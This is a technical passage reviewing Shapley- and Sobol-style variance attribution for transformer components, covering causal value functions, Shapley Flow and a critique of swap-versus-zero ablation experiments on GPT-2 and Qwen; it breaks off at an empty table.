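For two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that has probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters for which the distance is positive. They also show that gradient descent almost surely does not move the parameters into the set where the distance is zero.

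Their experiments agree with the theorem. In about five billion pairwise comparisons of 100,000 prompts, they found no two with the same last-token state at any layer they tested. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Prompts can also be recovered from hidden states in practice. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer states, although they used the states at every token position, not just the last.

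The theorem concerns the whole residual stream. It does not cover single components, because one head or MLP block writes only part of that sum. The same proof might extend to a block's or head's output if some setting of the parameters makes this output differ between the two prompts. It would not extend to neurons that output exactly zero on many prompts. For a given dataset, a researcher can check without a theorem whether a component ever gives the same activation vector twice.

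The limiting case is troubling because a tiny leak of information is enough to cause it. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are fair coins worth $+1$ or $-1$, and

$$A = X + 0.001Z, \qquad C = Z + 0.001X, \qquad Y = 2A + C .$$

Each component takes a different value on each of the four prompts, so both closed indices are 1 and both Shapley effects are 0.5. Without the leak, the effects would be 0.8 and 0.2. The closed index lets the observer use any function of the activation, including one that depends on the third decimal place.

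Rounding both activations to one decimal place removes the leak and restores scores of about 0.8 and 0.2. Cohort Shapley, the method of *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), relies on a similar idea. To explain one prediction, it starts with the average output over all observations, then narrows the average to observations that resemble the predicted case in one input after another. Each input gets credit for the resulting change in the average. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) explains that if the inputs are binned, this is the Shapley value for conditional means of the output given the bins. The method uses only input combinations that occur in the data, but its scores depend on what the researcher counts as similar, and there is no obvious rule for deciding this for an activation vector with hundreds of coordinates.

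The researcher could instead define the value of a set as the share of variance that a linear regression on that set explains. Statisticians have long used this version, called LMG, for regression models. It also gives about 0.8 and 0.2 in the example with the leak. But a block of GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so with fewer than 769 prompts, a regression on one block will usually fit any output exactly, as in the limiting case.

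The limiting case also undermines Iooss and Prieur's advice that an input with a Shapley effect close to zero makes no significant contribution and is safe to fix. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small identified the prompt, each would score 0.007. But fixing any one head at a recorded activation, and drawing the others from their distribution given that activation, would fix the prompt and leave no variance. With many components, a low score can mean that a component is unimportant or that it shares important information with many others.

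### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects to stop ignored inputs from receiving credit. These also average gains over orders, but with unequal weights. They use the total index $S^T_A$ as the value of a set and give the order $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_d)$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S^T_{\{\pi_1\}} \, S^T_{\{\pi_1,\pi_2\}} \cdots S^T_{\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_d\}}} .$$

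Orders that begin with inputs of small total index therefore count for more. The choice of the total index matters here, because with these weights it gives different results from the closed index. For two inputs, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{PME}_1 = \frac{S_{T_1}}{S_{T_1} + S_{T_2}},$$

so the inputs share the variance in proportion to what each would add if it came last. When $Y = X_1$, the total index of $X_2$ is zero. It gets nothing, at any correlation short of $\pm 1$.

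Herin and colleagues give a three-input example in which $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and the unused input $X_3$ has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the Shapley effects of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Their proportional marginal effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for any $\rho$ strictly between $-1$ and $1$. Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. An input with a positive Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero carries information about the output but isn't needed to compute it.

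A total index of zero would mean dividing by zero in the weights. Herin and colleagues avoid this by extending the formula. They take the largest sets of inputs with a total index of zero and use only the orders that begin with the members of one of these sets. An input gets a score of zero if it belongs to all of them.

In the toy network, the total indices of A and B are both zero, but the total index of the pair is 0.8. The largest sets with a total index of zero are therefore $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, so the formula keeps only orders that begin with A or B. Whichever of the two comes first adds nothing, the other adds 0.8, and C always adds 0.2. By symmetry, the orders that begin with A have half the total weight. The scores for A, B and C are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which equal their Shapley effects.

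B would get 0.4 even if the last step computed $2A + C$ and ignored B. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for ignored inputs, because the definition of an ignored input assumes that no input is a deterministic function of the others. Without that assumption, "ignored" would be ambiguous, since one can write $Y$ without A or without B, but not without both. Network components violate the assumption for the same reason that they violate non-perfect functional dependence.

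For the list A, C and R, A and C get 0 and R gets 1. This is because R equals the output, so $\{A, C\}$ has a total index of zero, and it is the only pair that does. The Shapley effects were 0.4 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.5 for R. A researcher who read the zeros as the engineers do would conclude that the network ignores A and C, even though they produce all its information.

Proportional marginal effects treat near-copies differently from exact copies. Let $Y = 3X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.99. The Shapley effects are 0.505 and 0.495, but the proportional marginal effects are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of the squared coefficients. The 9-to-1 split seems closer to what a researcher wants to know about two components that write similar information with different strengths. At a correlation of exactly 1, however, the proportional marginal effects jump to 0.5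 each, so the 9-to-1 split is as fragile as the decomposition of a slightly noisy copy.

These difficulties need not arise with the moderate dependence that engineers usually face. Foucault and colleagues applied both scores to software that estimates the radiation dose to a child's organs from a CT scan. The software has eight inputs, including the patient's age and the scanner settings. They found the scores complementary, and the proportional marginal effects ranked the inputs more clearly.

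### When equal credit is reasonable

Owen and Prieur defend the equal split in their extreme example by arguing that either input alone determines the output, so anyone predicting it could use either one. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) makes a similar case for predictive modelling. Earlier measures of how much worse a model predicts without a variable would give zero to each of two collinear predictors, whereas the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Similarly, A and B are equally useful to an auditor who can record a network's activations but not intervene, so a total index of zero for both would be misleading.

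It is unclear, however, how the auditor would use a score of 0.4. Recording A alone would explain 80% of the variance, and losing A while keeping B would leave the explained variance unchanged. The score is the expected gain from learning an activation when the activations become known in random order, and few auditors would plan to record them that way. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should depend on all possible subsets, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Expressing the value as a share of variance explains what it means, but not why it should depend on every subset. An auditor who can record only one activation should use the first-order index.

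The axioms don't settle this, because they only specify how to divide an already chosen value. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) conclude in *Beyond Shapley Values* that "an allocation cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". Closed indices are computed from recordings alone, which cannot distinguish $A + B + C$ from $2A + C$, so no rule for dividing them, equal or proportional, can reveal whether the network uses B. To find out, a researcher must bring in other information, for instance by defining the value of a set through ablations or by using the known order of computation to decide which causal effects to credit.

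## Should a score respect the causal order of the network?

Engineers often know that two inputs are correlated without knowing why. Software for causal Shapley scores, such as *shapr* (2025), therefore has users supply at least a partial causal order. In a neural network, the code fixes this order, and a researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun everything after it to distinguish a component that the network uses from one that only carries the same information. These interventions do not determine how to divide credit between a component and the later components that pass its signal on.

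### Three value functions

A Shapley score needs a value for every set $S$ of inputs, and so needs a rule for the inputs outside the set. Most of this literature explains one prediction at a time. If $f$ is the model and $x$ is the case to explain, there are three main rules:

- Conditioning on observed values: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The other inputs follow their distribution among cases that have the values $x_S$.
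- Setting values by intervention: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Here "do" is the causality researcher Judea Pearl's notation for forcing variables to take certain values. Whatever depends on them reacts, but their own causes do not.
- Drawing from the marginal distribution: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution and react to nothing.

To score variance, we let $x$ vary over real cases and divide the variance of $v(S)$ by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. With conditioning, this ratio is the closed index. With the other two rules, the values in $S$ still come from their joint distribution, so A and its copy B always have equal values when $S$ contains both.

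In the toy network, where $Y = A + B + C$, the rules give different values even for single components. Under conditioning, the value of B is its first-order index of 0.8, because observing B also reveals A. Forcing B to equal $b$ leaves A unchanged, so the expected output is $b$ and the value is only 0.2, the same as under the marginal rule. Forcing A also changes B, so A has a value of 0.8 under both conditioning and intervention. Its value is only 0.2 under the marginal rule, where B does not change in response to A.

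### The dispute over the right rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditioning is the wrong rule because it credits inputs that the model ignores. In their example, the model ignores an input that is an exact copy of the one it uses. Conditioning splits the credit equally between the two, while the marginal rule gives the ignored copy none.

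One justification for the marginal rule is that it intervenes on the algorithm's inputs. If someone enters a different age into a program, the education input stays the same, even if age affects education in the world. For this reason, many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional". According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, use them by default.

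The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on impossible cases. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), which addresses the same problem, rejects the marginal rule altogether. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how attackers can also exploit the rule. They take a model that bases its predictions for real people solely on a sensitive feature such as race, and change its output only on unrealistic inputs. The marginal Shapley values then give race no credit.

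*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) studies a case closer to a neural network, because one feature is a function of another. A loan applicant's age determines a category called life stage. Kernel SHAP, which uses the marginal rule, tries impossible combinations such as age 35 with life stage "older". For one rejected applicant, it ranks life stage first, with a score of 0.23. Excluding these combinations reduces the life stage score to 0 and puts age first. The classifier must still read the life stage column, because the marginal score would be zero if it didn't. The restricted score instead credits age, which is where the information in that column came from.

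Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the features themselves, so that a change in one feature affects the features it causes. In one example, a model predicts 6,117 bicycle rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3, 2012, when both days were about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal Shapley values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But season affects temperature, and 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values credit both season and temperature, so the two days get different explanations.

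Conditioning can even reverse the sign of a score. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) explain a model that predicts mortality from health data. For one person, conditioning gave age a score of $-0.26$, as if being older were protective, while the marginal rule gave $+0.10$. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone even older, so learning their actual age after the magnesium level lowered the predicted risk.

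*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) links the marginal rule to debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditioning to predictive importance. Interpretability researchers usually want mechanisms, which favours some kind of intervention. But the network computes B from A rather than receiving it as an input. Wang and colleagues frame the choice as a question of which part of the causal graph counts as the model. If the model is only the final sum, then A and B are separate inputs and the marginal rule is appropriate. If the model includes the step that copies A, then B has to change when A does.

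### Admitting only causal orders

Frye and colleagues keep conditioning but change the weights of the orders. An asymmetric Shapley value is

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr],$$

where the weights $w(\pi)$ sum to one. In its main causal version, only orders in which known causes precede their effects have positive weight. The scores still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry.

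In the toy network, only the three orders that place A before B remain. In each, A adds 0.8, B adds 0 and C adds 0.2, so these are their scores. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, defend this kind of answer with the example of two identical videos, one of which is an unauthorised copy. They argue that the creator of the original should get all the credit, even though both videos contain the same information.

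Using even a rough causal order can reveal importance that the symmetric score doesn't show. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before all other features. Sex had a fairly small symmetric score but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

If the list includes all common causes, conditioning and intervention give the same asymmetric score. In a causal order, the known inputs always include their own causes, so forcing them to their observed values has the same effect as observing them. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, value this property because it lets them compute causal scores from observations alone. But the toy network produces the same recordings whether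 its last step computes $A + B + C$, $2A + C$ or $2B + C$, so the asymmetric score is the same for all three, although B does nothing in $2A + C$ and passes on A's whole effect in $2B + C$.

Heskes and colleagues point out another drawback of asymmetric scores. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither coin alone helps predict the output. Symmetric scores give the two coins equal credit, but if we declare that one coin precedes the other, asymmetric scores give all the credit to the later coin, even if the causal link between them has zero strength. In a transformer, every block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks, however little it uses them. Asymmetric scores would therefore tend to credit early components for shared information and late components for interactions.

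### Intervening in every order

The alternative is to define the value function by intervention and average each component's contribution to the variance over all orders. C adds 0.2 in every order, so only the order of A and B matters. If A comes first, it adds 0.8 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 0.2, and setting A as well adds the other 0.6. The scores are therefore 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C.

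Whether a copy deserves credit depends on which kind of influence the score measures. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) compare two kinds, using the example of three authors who pass a document along, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote. By this standard, a component that only copies contributes nothing, as in the asymmetric score. But the second author could also have changed the first section, and so had influence over text that someone else wrote. B's score of 0.1 reflects this second kind of influence, since altering B's activation would change the output even though B normally adds no information of its own.

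The table gives the scores of A and B for the three networks with identical recordings. C always scores 0.2.

| Last step | Conditioning, all orders | Causal orders only | Intervention, all orders | Marginal rule, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2A + C$ | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| $A + B + C$ | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| $2B + C$ | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.8 |

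Only intervention and the marginal rule distinguish all three networks, because only they use information about states that real prompts do not produce. The marginal rule gives A a score of zero in the last network, although changing A would change the output as much as changing B would.

Intervention in all orders satisfies all four Shapley axioms. A and B get different scores, but this is consistent with symmetry because forcing one does not have the same effect as forcing the other. However, scores can be negative. Suppose the last step computes $3A - 2B$, so that B, the later component, cancels most of A's contribution. On real prompts the output equals $A$ and has variance 1. Forcing B alone gives an expected output of $-2b$, which has variance 4, and forcing A as well brings the variance back to 1. A's gain is 1 when it comes first and $-3$ when it comes second, so its score is the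 average, $-1$, while B scores 2. A share of variance of $-1$ is hard to interpret, and cancellation between components is common enough in real networks for this to matter.

The value by intervention can also be defined in more than one way. Under conditioning, the explained and remaining variance always add up to the total. Forcing B in the original toy network gives an explained variance of 1 and a remaining variance of 2, but the output variance was 5. The missing 2 came from A and B varying together, which the intervention prevents. Janzing and colleagues (2020) consider a value function based on how much the remaining variance falls. With this choice, the scores for A, B and C become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A researcher who reports a "causal Shapley effect" therefore needs to say which variance it divides.

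### Direct and indirect effects

Both 0.7 and 0.8 combine two routes by which A affects the output, one straight to the final sum and one through B. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, separates such routes. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) gives the standard linear model, in which a mediator $M$ passes on part of the effect of $X$:

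$$M = \alpha X + \epsilon_M, \qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma M + \epsilon_Y .$$

Raising $X$ by one unit has a direct effect of $\beta$ and an indirect effect of $\alpha\gamma$, and the total effect is their sum. In the toy network, $X$ is A, $M$ is B, and $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$, so the direct and indirect effects are each one unit and the total effect is two.

The direct and indirect routes no longer look equal in variance terms. Swapping A scores 0.8 if B recomputes and 0.2 if B keeps its old value, so subtraction would give the indirect route 0.6, three times as much as the direct one. The error comes from squaring the total effect, which gives $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$. Each route accounts for 1 of this, and their covariance accounts for the other 2. As shares of the output variance, these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A researcher who wants to compare routes should therefore subtract the effects on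 each prompt before squaring them.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines the natural direct effect of a step as the change in outcome when every later step stays as it was in the original run. It calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. The paper warns that the two therefore add up to the total by definition, so checking their sum does not test the measurements.

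Heskes and colleagues split each causal Shapley value in a similar way, and show that marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses mediation to look for intermediate steps inside a transformer. For example, to get from "Chicago" to "Washington D.C.", the model may first identify the country as the USA. The paper swaps activations between matched prompts to find components that carry this intermediate concept. Such components could matter a great deal even if they have little direct effect on the answer.

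*Through the Looking Glass* found that the later half of the layers in a trained transformer received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. Judged by direct credit alone, the early layers would have looked much less important than they did in the ablation.

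### When the embedding takes all the credit

If we credit the earliest cause, we should credit the prompt's embedding instead of A, since A's activation comes from it. Suppose we add the embedding $E = (X, Z)$ to the list. It determines every activation and precedes every component, so in every causal order it adds 1 and A, B and C add 0, and these are their asymmetric scores. The same happens in any deterministic network whose components all process the prompt.

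Leaving the embedding out moves the same problem to the first layer. If the output of GPT-2 small's first attention block differs for every prompt in the dataset, that block gets a score of 1 and the other 23 blocks get 0. If we score heads instead, and the output of each of the first layer's twelve heads differs for every prompt, those heads share all the credit. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite ordering, in which effects precede their causes. That ordering would give all the credit to the final residual stream if it were one of the scored components.

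Intrinsic contributions have the same difficulty. Janzing and colleagues (2020) and Gao and Zhao both credit a variable only for randomness it does not inherit from its causes. A trained network normally adds no randomness between the embedding and the logits, so all its components would score zero. Gao and Zhao apply their measure to a small two-layer network, but they add independent noise to each second-layer node.

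Intervention in all orders gives a less extreme result. With the embedding on the list, the scores are about 0.47 for the embedding, 0.37 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.10 for C. A, B and C keep their ranking but together account for just over half of the variance. The network hasn't changed, but A's score has fallen from 0.7 to 0.37 because the list includes the source of its input.

### Crediting edges instead of components

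Shapley Flow avoids this competition by assigning credit to the edges of the causal graph. Wang and colleagues compare an input with a background case and treat each edge as a channel that transmits one node's new value to the next. The algorithm follows a path from a source to the output, updating each node along the way, and credits the resulting change in the output to every edge on that path. It repeats this for the other paths, then averages the credits over all the orders that a depth-first search can produce.

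In the toy network, changing $x$ and $z$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3. The edge from the embedding to A gets a credit of 2. The edges from A to the output, from A to B and from B to the output get 1 each, as do the two edges on C's path. The credit entering each intermediate node equals the credit leaving it. The edges in any cut that separates the embedding from the output have a total credit of 3.

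Each of these credits becomes a share of variance when it is multiplied by the output's deviation from its mean, averaged over prompts and divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. With the average output as the baseline, A passes on 0.8 of the variance, half directly and half through B. B passes on 0.4 and C 0.2. The embedding passes on 1 without reducing any component's credit. The scores of A, B and C add up to 1.4, so they do not satisfy efficiency across components. Scores sum to one only across a cut, where no path is counted twice.

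Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that flow methods give intermediate nodes no credit for variation of their own. This is a serious problem for features such as blood pressure, which depends on much besides age. It matters less in a neural network, where intermediate components have no such variation. Sun, Liu and colleagues also object to asymmetric values because these never credit a cause for cooperating with its effects, which was the problem in the exclusive-or example.

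Wang and colleagues found that Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects exactly in linear models, where one order is enough. The method is harder to apply to large nonlinear networks. In GPT-2 small, the 24 blocks, the embedding and the output are connected by 325 edges but 16,777,216 paths, since a path can pass through any subset of the blocks. Shapley Flow also uses off-distribution states, because one path may already carry the new value while another still carries the old one.

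*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) instead passes credit backwards through a transformer. At an MLP block, for example, credit goes first to the neurons that pushed the output in the relevant direction, then to the earlier components that wrote those neurons' inputs, in proportion to their contributions. This proportional rule replaces Shapley Flow's average over orders, so researchers would still need to cut connections to check whether the credits match the effects.

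## What have Sobol-style measurements on neural networks found?

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) first applied Sobol indices to neural networks, using them to score masked regions of an image. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, deleting pixels in order of their total index lowered an image classifier's score for the correct class about as quickly as deleting them in the order given by the best gradient method.

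The same method's scores also depended on the masking rate. The default masks removed half the words in film reviews, and the resulting rankings scored 0.598 at best for the language model BERT, where lower is better. Deleting one word at a time scored 0.531. Masks that removed far fewer words improved the method's score to 0.527.

### Swapping and zeroing the same block

Guo and colleagues apply the redraw formula to the attention and MLP blocks of a transformer. For each block and prompt, they run the network once with a donor's activation in place of the block's own and once with zeros. They intervene only at the last token of the prompt, where the network predicts the answer. Both scores are mean squared changes in the output divided by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and the method's new quantity is their difference,

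$$\delta = ST_{\mathrm{swap}} - ST_{\mathrm{zero}} .$$

If $\delta$ is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, and they call the block a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call the block a substrate, because the network depends more on its presence than on the information it carries about the particular prompt. The label depends on the task and the donors, so the same block can be a content channel on one task and a substrate on another.

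Each donor comes from the ten prompts most similar to the original in the logit difference and in each layer's contribution to it. There are three tasks, each with 500 pairs of prompts: factual recall, with prompts from the CounterFact dataset; indirect object identification (IOI), where the prompt ends with a phrase such as "Mary gave the apple to" and the network has to name the recipient; and induction, where the network has to continue a repeated sequence. The models are GPT-2 small, run with three random seeds, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model with 56 blocks, run with two.

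### The first MLP block in factual recall

On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block has the highest swap score of the 24 blocks, at 0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.24). The usual methods rank it no higher than ninth. The block's score when zeroed is 0.078, so the difference between the two scores, $\delta$, is 0.103, and their ratio is 2.31. On indirect object identification (IOI), the block's $\delta$ is $-0.122$, and the attention blocks of the tenth and eleventh layers have the largest positive $\delta$ values, 0.446 and 0.237.

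Guo and colleagues tested what information the blocks carry by comparing donors that shared the prompt's subject, its relation, or neither, with 141 pairs for each condition.

| Donor | Swap score, first MLP block | Swap score, tenth-layer attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

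The first MLP block mostly carries the relation, and the tenth-layer attention block mostly carries the subject. The attention result agrees with earlier work. When the heads in the last three layers were scored separately, the top one was a tenth-layer head that other researchers had already linked to retrieving facts.

If the subject and the relation contribute additively, as the paper's theory assumes, the table also gives the size of each contribution. For the first MLP block, the relation accounts for 0.133, the subject for 0.042, and anything else that differs between prompts for 0.039. The last figure would include any interaction between subject and relation.

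One of their checks counts against this result. Same-subject donors matched the original prompts less closely than same-relation donors did, with a median gap in the logit difference 1.63 times as large. Looser matching could inflate the same-subject score, which is the higher of the two in the first MLP block, so it may overstate the relation effect there, although they call that effect conservative. It does make the effect conservative in the attention block, where the same-subject score is the lower one. The bias in the MLP block is probably small, though, because even random donors gave that block about the same score as matched ones.

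The effect attributed to the relation may also come mostly from the prompt's last token. Only one attention block comes before the first MLP block, so at the last token the MLP block receives little besides that token and whatever the attention block has gathered. Swapping the MLP block's output between "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and "Cologne Carnival can be found in" may largely replace "by" with "in". This would explain why donors with the same relation, whose prompts often end in the same word, do less damage. It would also explain the negative $\delta$ on IOI, where prompts usually end in "to", so a swap changes little.

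The effect also varies greatly between relations. The swap score of the first MLP block is 0.93 for "owned by", 0.57 for occupations and 0.35 for genres, but it exceeds 0.10 for only 11 of the 22 relations with enough prompts. The Yahoo example that opens the paper comes from "owned by", the relation with the largest effect.

In Qwen, the first attention block has the largest swap effect on factual recall, but its $\delta$ is strongly negative, so it is a substrate by the paper's definition. The first MLP block has a modest positive $\delta$ and a swap-to-zero ratio of 5.37. The first layer is therefore important in both models, but its most important block has a different role in each.

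### A ratio of two is the baseline

The factor of two between swap scores and zero-ablation scores matters here. If a block contributes $m + v$ to the output, where $m$ is the same for every prompt and $v$ varies with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then

$$\frac{ST_{\mathrm{swap}}}{ST_{\mathrm{zero}}} = \frac{2s^2}{s^2 + m^2} \le 2 .$$

A block with no fixed contribution gets a ratio of exactly two, even if the network just adds the block's output to everything else. The sign of $\delta$ therefore shows whether the varying part of a contribution is larger than its fixed part, but it isn't evidence that later layers treat wrong content differently from missing content.

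Zeroing isn't a random draw, so $ST_{\mathrm{zero}}$ isn't a Sobol index at all, despite the shared denominator.

Guo and colleagues derive essentially the same formula. Their fourth proposition splits a block's output into prompt-specific content and a constant substrate, and the ratio of the two scores it predicts never exceeds two. In their simulation of a block without a substrate, the scores are 1.035 and 0.501. The observed 2.31 should therefore be compared with two, and the interval around the swap score is wide enough that the excess could be noise. The ratio of 5.37 in Qwen is much harder to explain as noise, as is the ratio of about four for GPT-2's tenth-layer attention block in a rerun of the factual-recall experiment. Ratios this large suggest that the donor's activation misleads later layers, although both involve small scores, which make ratios unstable.

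They anticipate part of this criticism, describing zeroing as one deletion method among several and saying that $\delta$ does not show in general whether the network needs a block. They also repeated the comparison with mean ablation and again found positive differences for both blocks. The table below lists their scores for each kind of replacement. The last two rows come from the rerun, in which the matched swap scored 0.170 and 0.038.

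| Replacement | First MLP block | Tenth-layer attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random donor from the same task | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Donor from the IOI task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Average activation | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The mean-ablation check is a weak test because it cannot fail in the additive model. Mean ablation changes the output by only $v$, so its score is always half the swap score, and the difference between the two scores is positive for any block that varies. The observed differences are smaller than this model predicts.

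The scores also conflict with the description of mean ablation as gentler. In the additive model, replacing a block's output with its average can never do more damage than replacing it with zero, yet here it does more damage in both blocks. For the first MLP block, the interval around the mean-ablation score starts at 0.078, so sampling error might explain the difference. If it doesn't, the content-and-substrate model doesn't describe how the network responds to these blocks, and the sign of $\delta$ can't be interpreted as it is in that model.

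Gaussian noise contains no content from any prompt, yet it scores higher than zeroing in both blocks, so a higher score than zeroing doesn't require meaningful content. However, real donor activations do about twice as much damage as noise in the first MLP block, which is better evidence that content matters there.

It is also unclear whether swapping moved the first MLP block to the top of the ranking. In their appendix on mean ablation, Guo and colleagues report that both mean ablation and zero ablation rank this block first, but their main text ranks it ninth under zero ablation. The two rankings may summarize the effects differently. The pruning test, for instance, ranks blocks by how much zeroing lowers the logit difference on average. If zeroing a block raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others, the average can be small while the mean square is large. In that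 case, squaring would explain the block's rise from ninth to first, and a researcher could have found it by squaring the effects of an ordinary ablation. The refined form of attribution patching, however, ranked the block between 9th and 14th under every way of averaging they tried.

### How close is the swap score to a Sobol index?

The bound on the gap between the swap score and the ideal index was $(16\,b\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}})/v_0$. Both error terms are defined using $h$, the output as a function of all the blocks' activations, each treated as a separate input. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ bounds the root-mean-square difference between the experiment's output and the value of $h$ at the intended activations. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ bounds how much the variance of $h$ and the mean squared effect of redrawing one block would change if the blocks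 were independent.

These are almost the same quantities that make up the index, so the theorem is mostly a statement that the two scores are close if their numerators and denominators are close. Estimating $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ for GPT-2 would require running the network on independent activations, which the method is meant to avoid.

Guo and colleagues tested the bound in a simulation with two blocks, where the second takes the first's output as input. They varied how strongly the second block depended on the first and added random noise to the final output. The error stayed below the bound in all 16 cases that met the theorem's conditions. But the noise was the only source of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$. When they removed the noise, they set $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ to exactly zero, even where the second block depended on the first. In a real swap, later blocks recompute their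 activations, whereas $h$ holds them fixed. The simulation leaves out the error from this difference, which is the error most likely to matter in a transformer.

Another of their experiments measured how much of the first MLP block's effect passes through later blocks. They swapped the first MLP block, then held the late attention and MLP blocks at their original activations. Holding them fixed removed 0.82 of the mean squared change in the output (interval 0.77 to 0.86). The late MLP blocks alone accounted for 0.57, the late attention blocks alone for 0.17, and the two jointly for 0.08. They take this as evidence that the signal reaches the output through later computation, not just along the residual stream. That conclusion seems right, but it also means that the swap score is far from what it would be with the other blocks held fixed. Holding only the late blocks lowers the score from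 0.181 to about 0.03.

We can use these measurements to estimate the size of the bound. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $Y$. A swap score of 0.181 means a root-mean-square change of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.181}\,\sigma \approx 0.60\sigma$. With the late blocks held fixed, the change is $\sqrt{0.18} \times 0.60\sigma \approx 0.26\sigma$, so the outputs with and without recomputation must differ by at least $0.34\sigma$. If holding the late blocks is a fair substitute for holding all the others, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ is at least that large. The constant $b$ bounds the output, so it is at least $\sigma$. If $v_0$ is about $\sigma^2$, the first term of the bound alone is at least $16 \times 0.34 \approx 5.4$. The ideal index lies between 0 and 1, so a bound this large does not constrain it.

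The theorem probably doesn't apply here anyway. Its conditions require $4b\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ to be at most $v_0/2$ and imply that $v_0/2$ is at most $\sigma^2$, but by the same estimate $4b\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ is at least $1.36\sigma^2$. Holding the middle layers fixed as well could change these figures, but it would have to increase the remaining effect considerably for the bound to apply. The swap score still measures the total effect of replacing what a block writes, but the argument that it approximates a Sobol index fails.

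The warning flag for scores above one misses some unreliable scores. In GPT-2, it applied to 3 of 72 combinations of block and task: the first attention block on IOI and on induction, and the first MLP block on induction. On one induction prompt, the network gave the correct word "refining" a probability of 0.81, but swapping the first MLP block dropped the word to 3,408th place. The flag rightly excludes such cases. But it doesn't exclude the first MLP block's score of 0.181 on factual recall, which is well below one even though recomputation moves it far from the ideal index. When a block is zeroed, a score above one may simply reflect a large fixed contribution.

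### The pruning test

In a practical check on factual recall, Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked blocks and zeroed the rest at the last token. The intact network was 91.2% accurate. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of the original logit difference that remained.

| Blocks kept | Ranked by swaps | Ranked by zeroing | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
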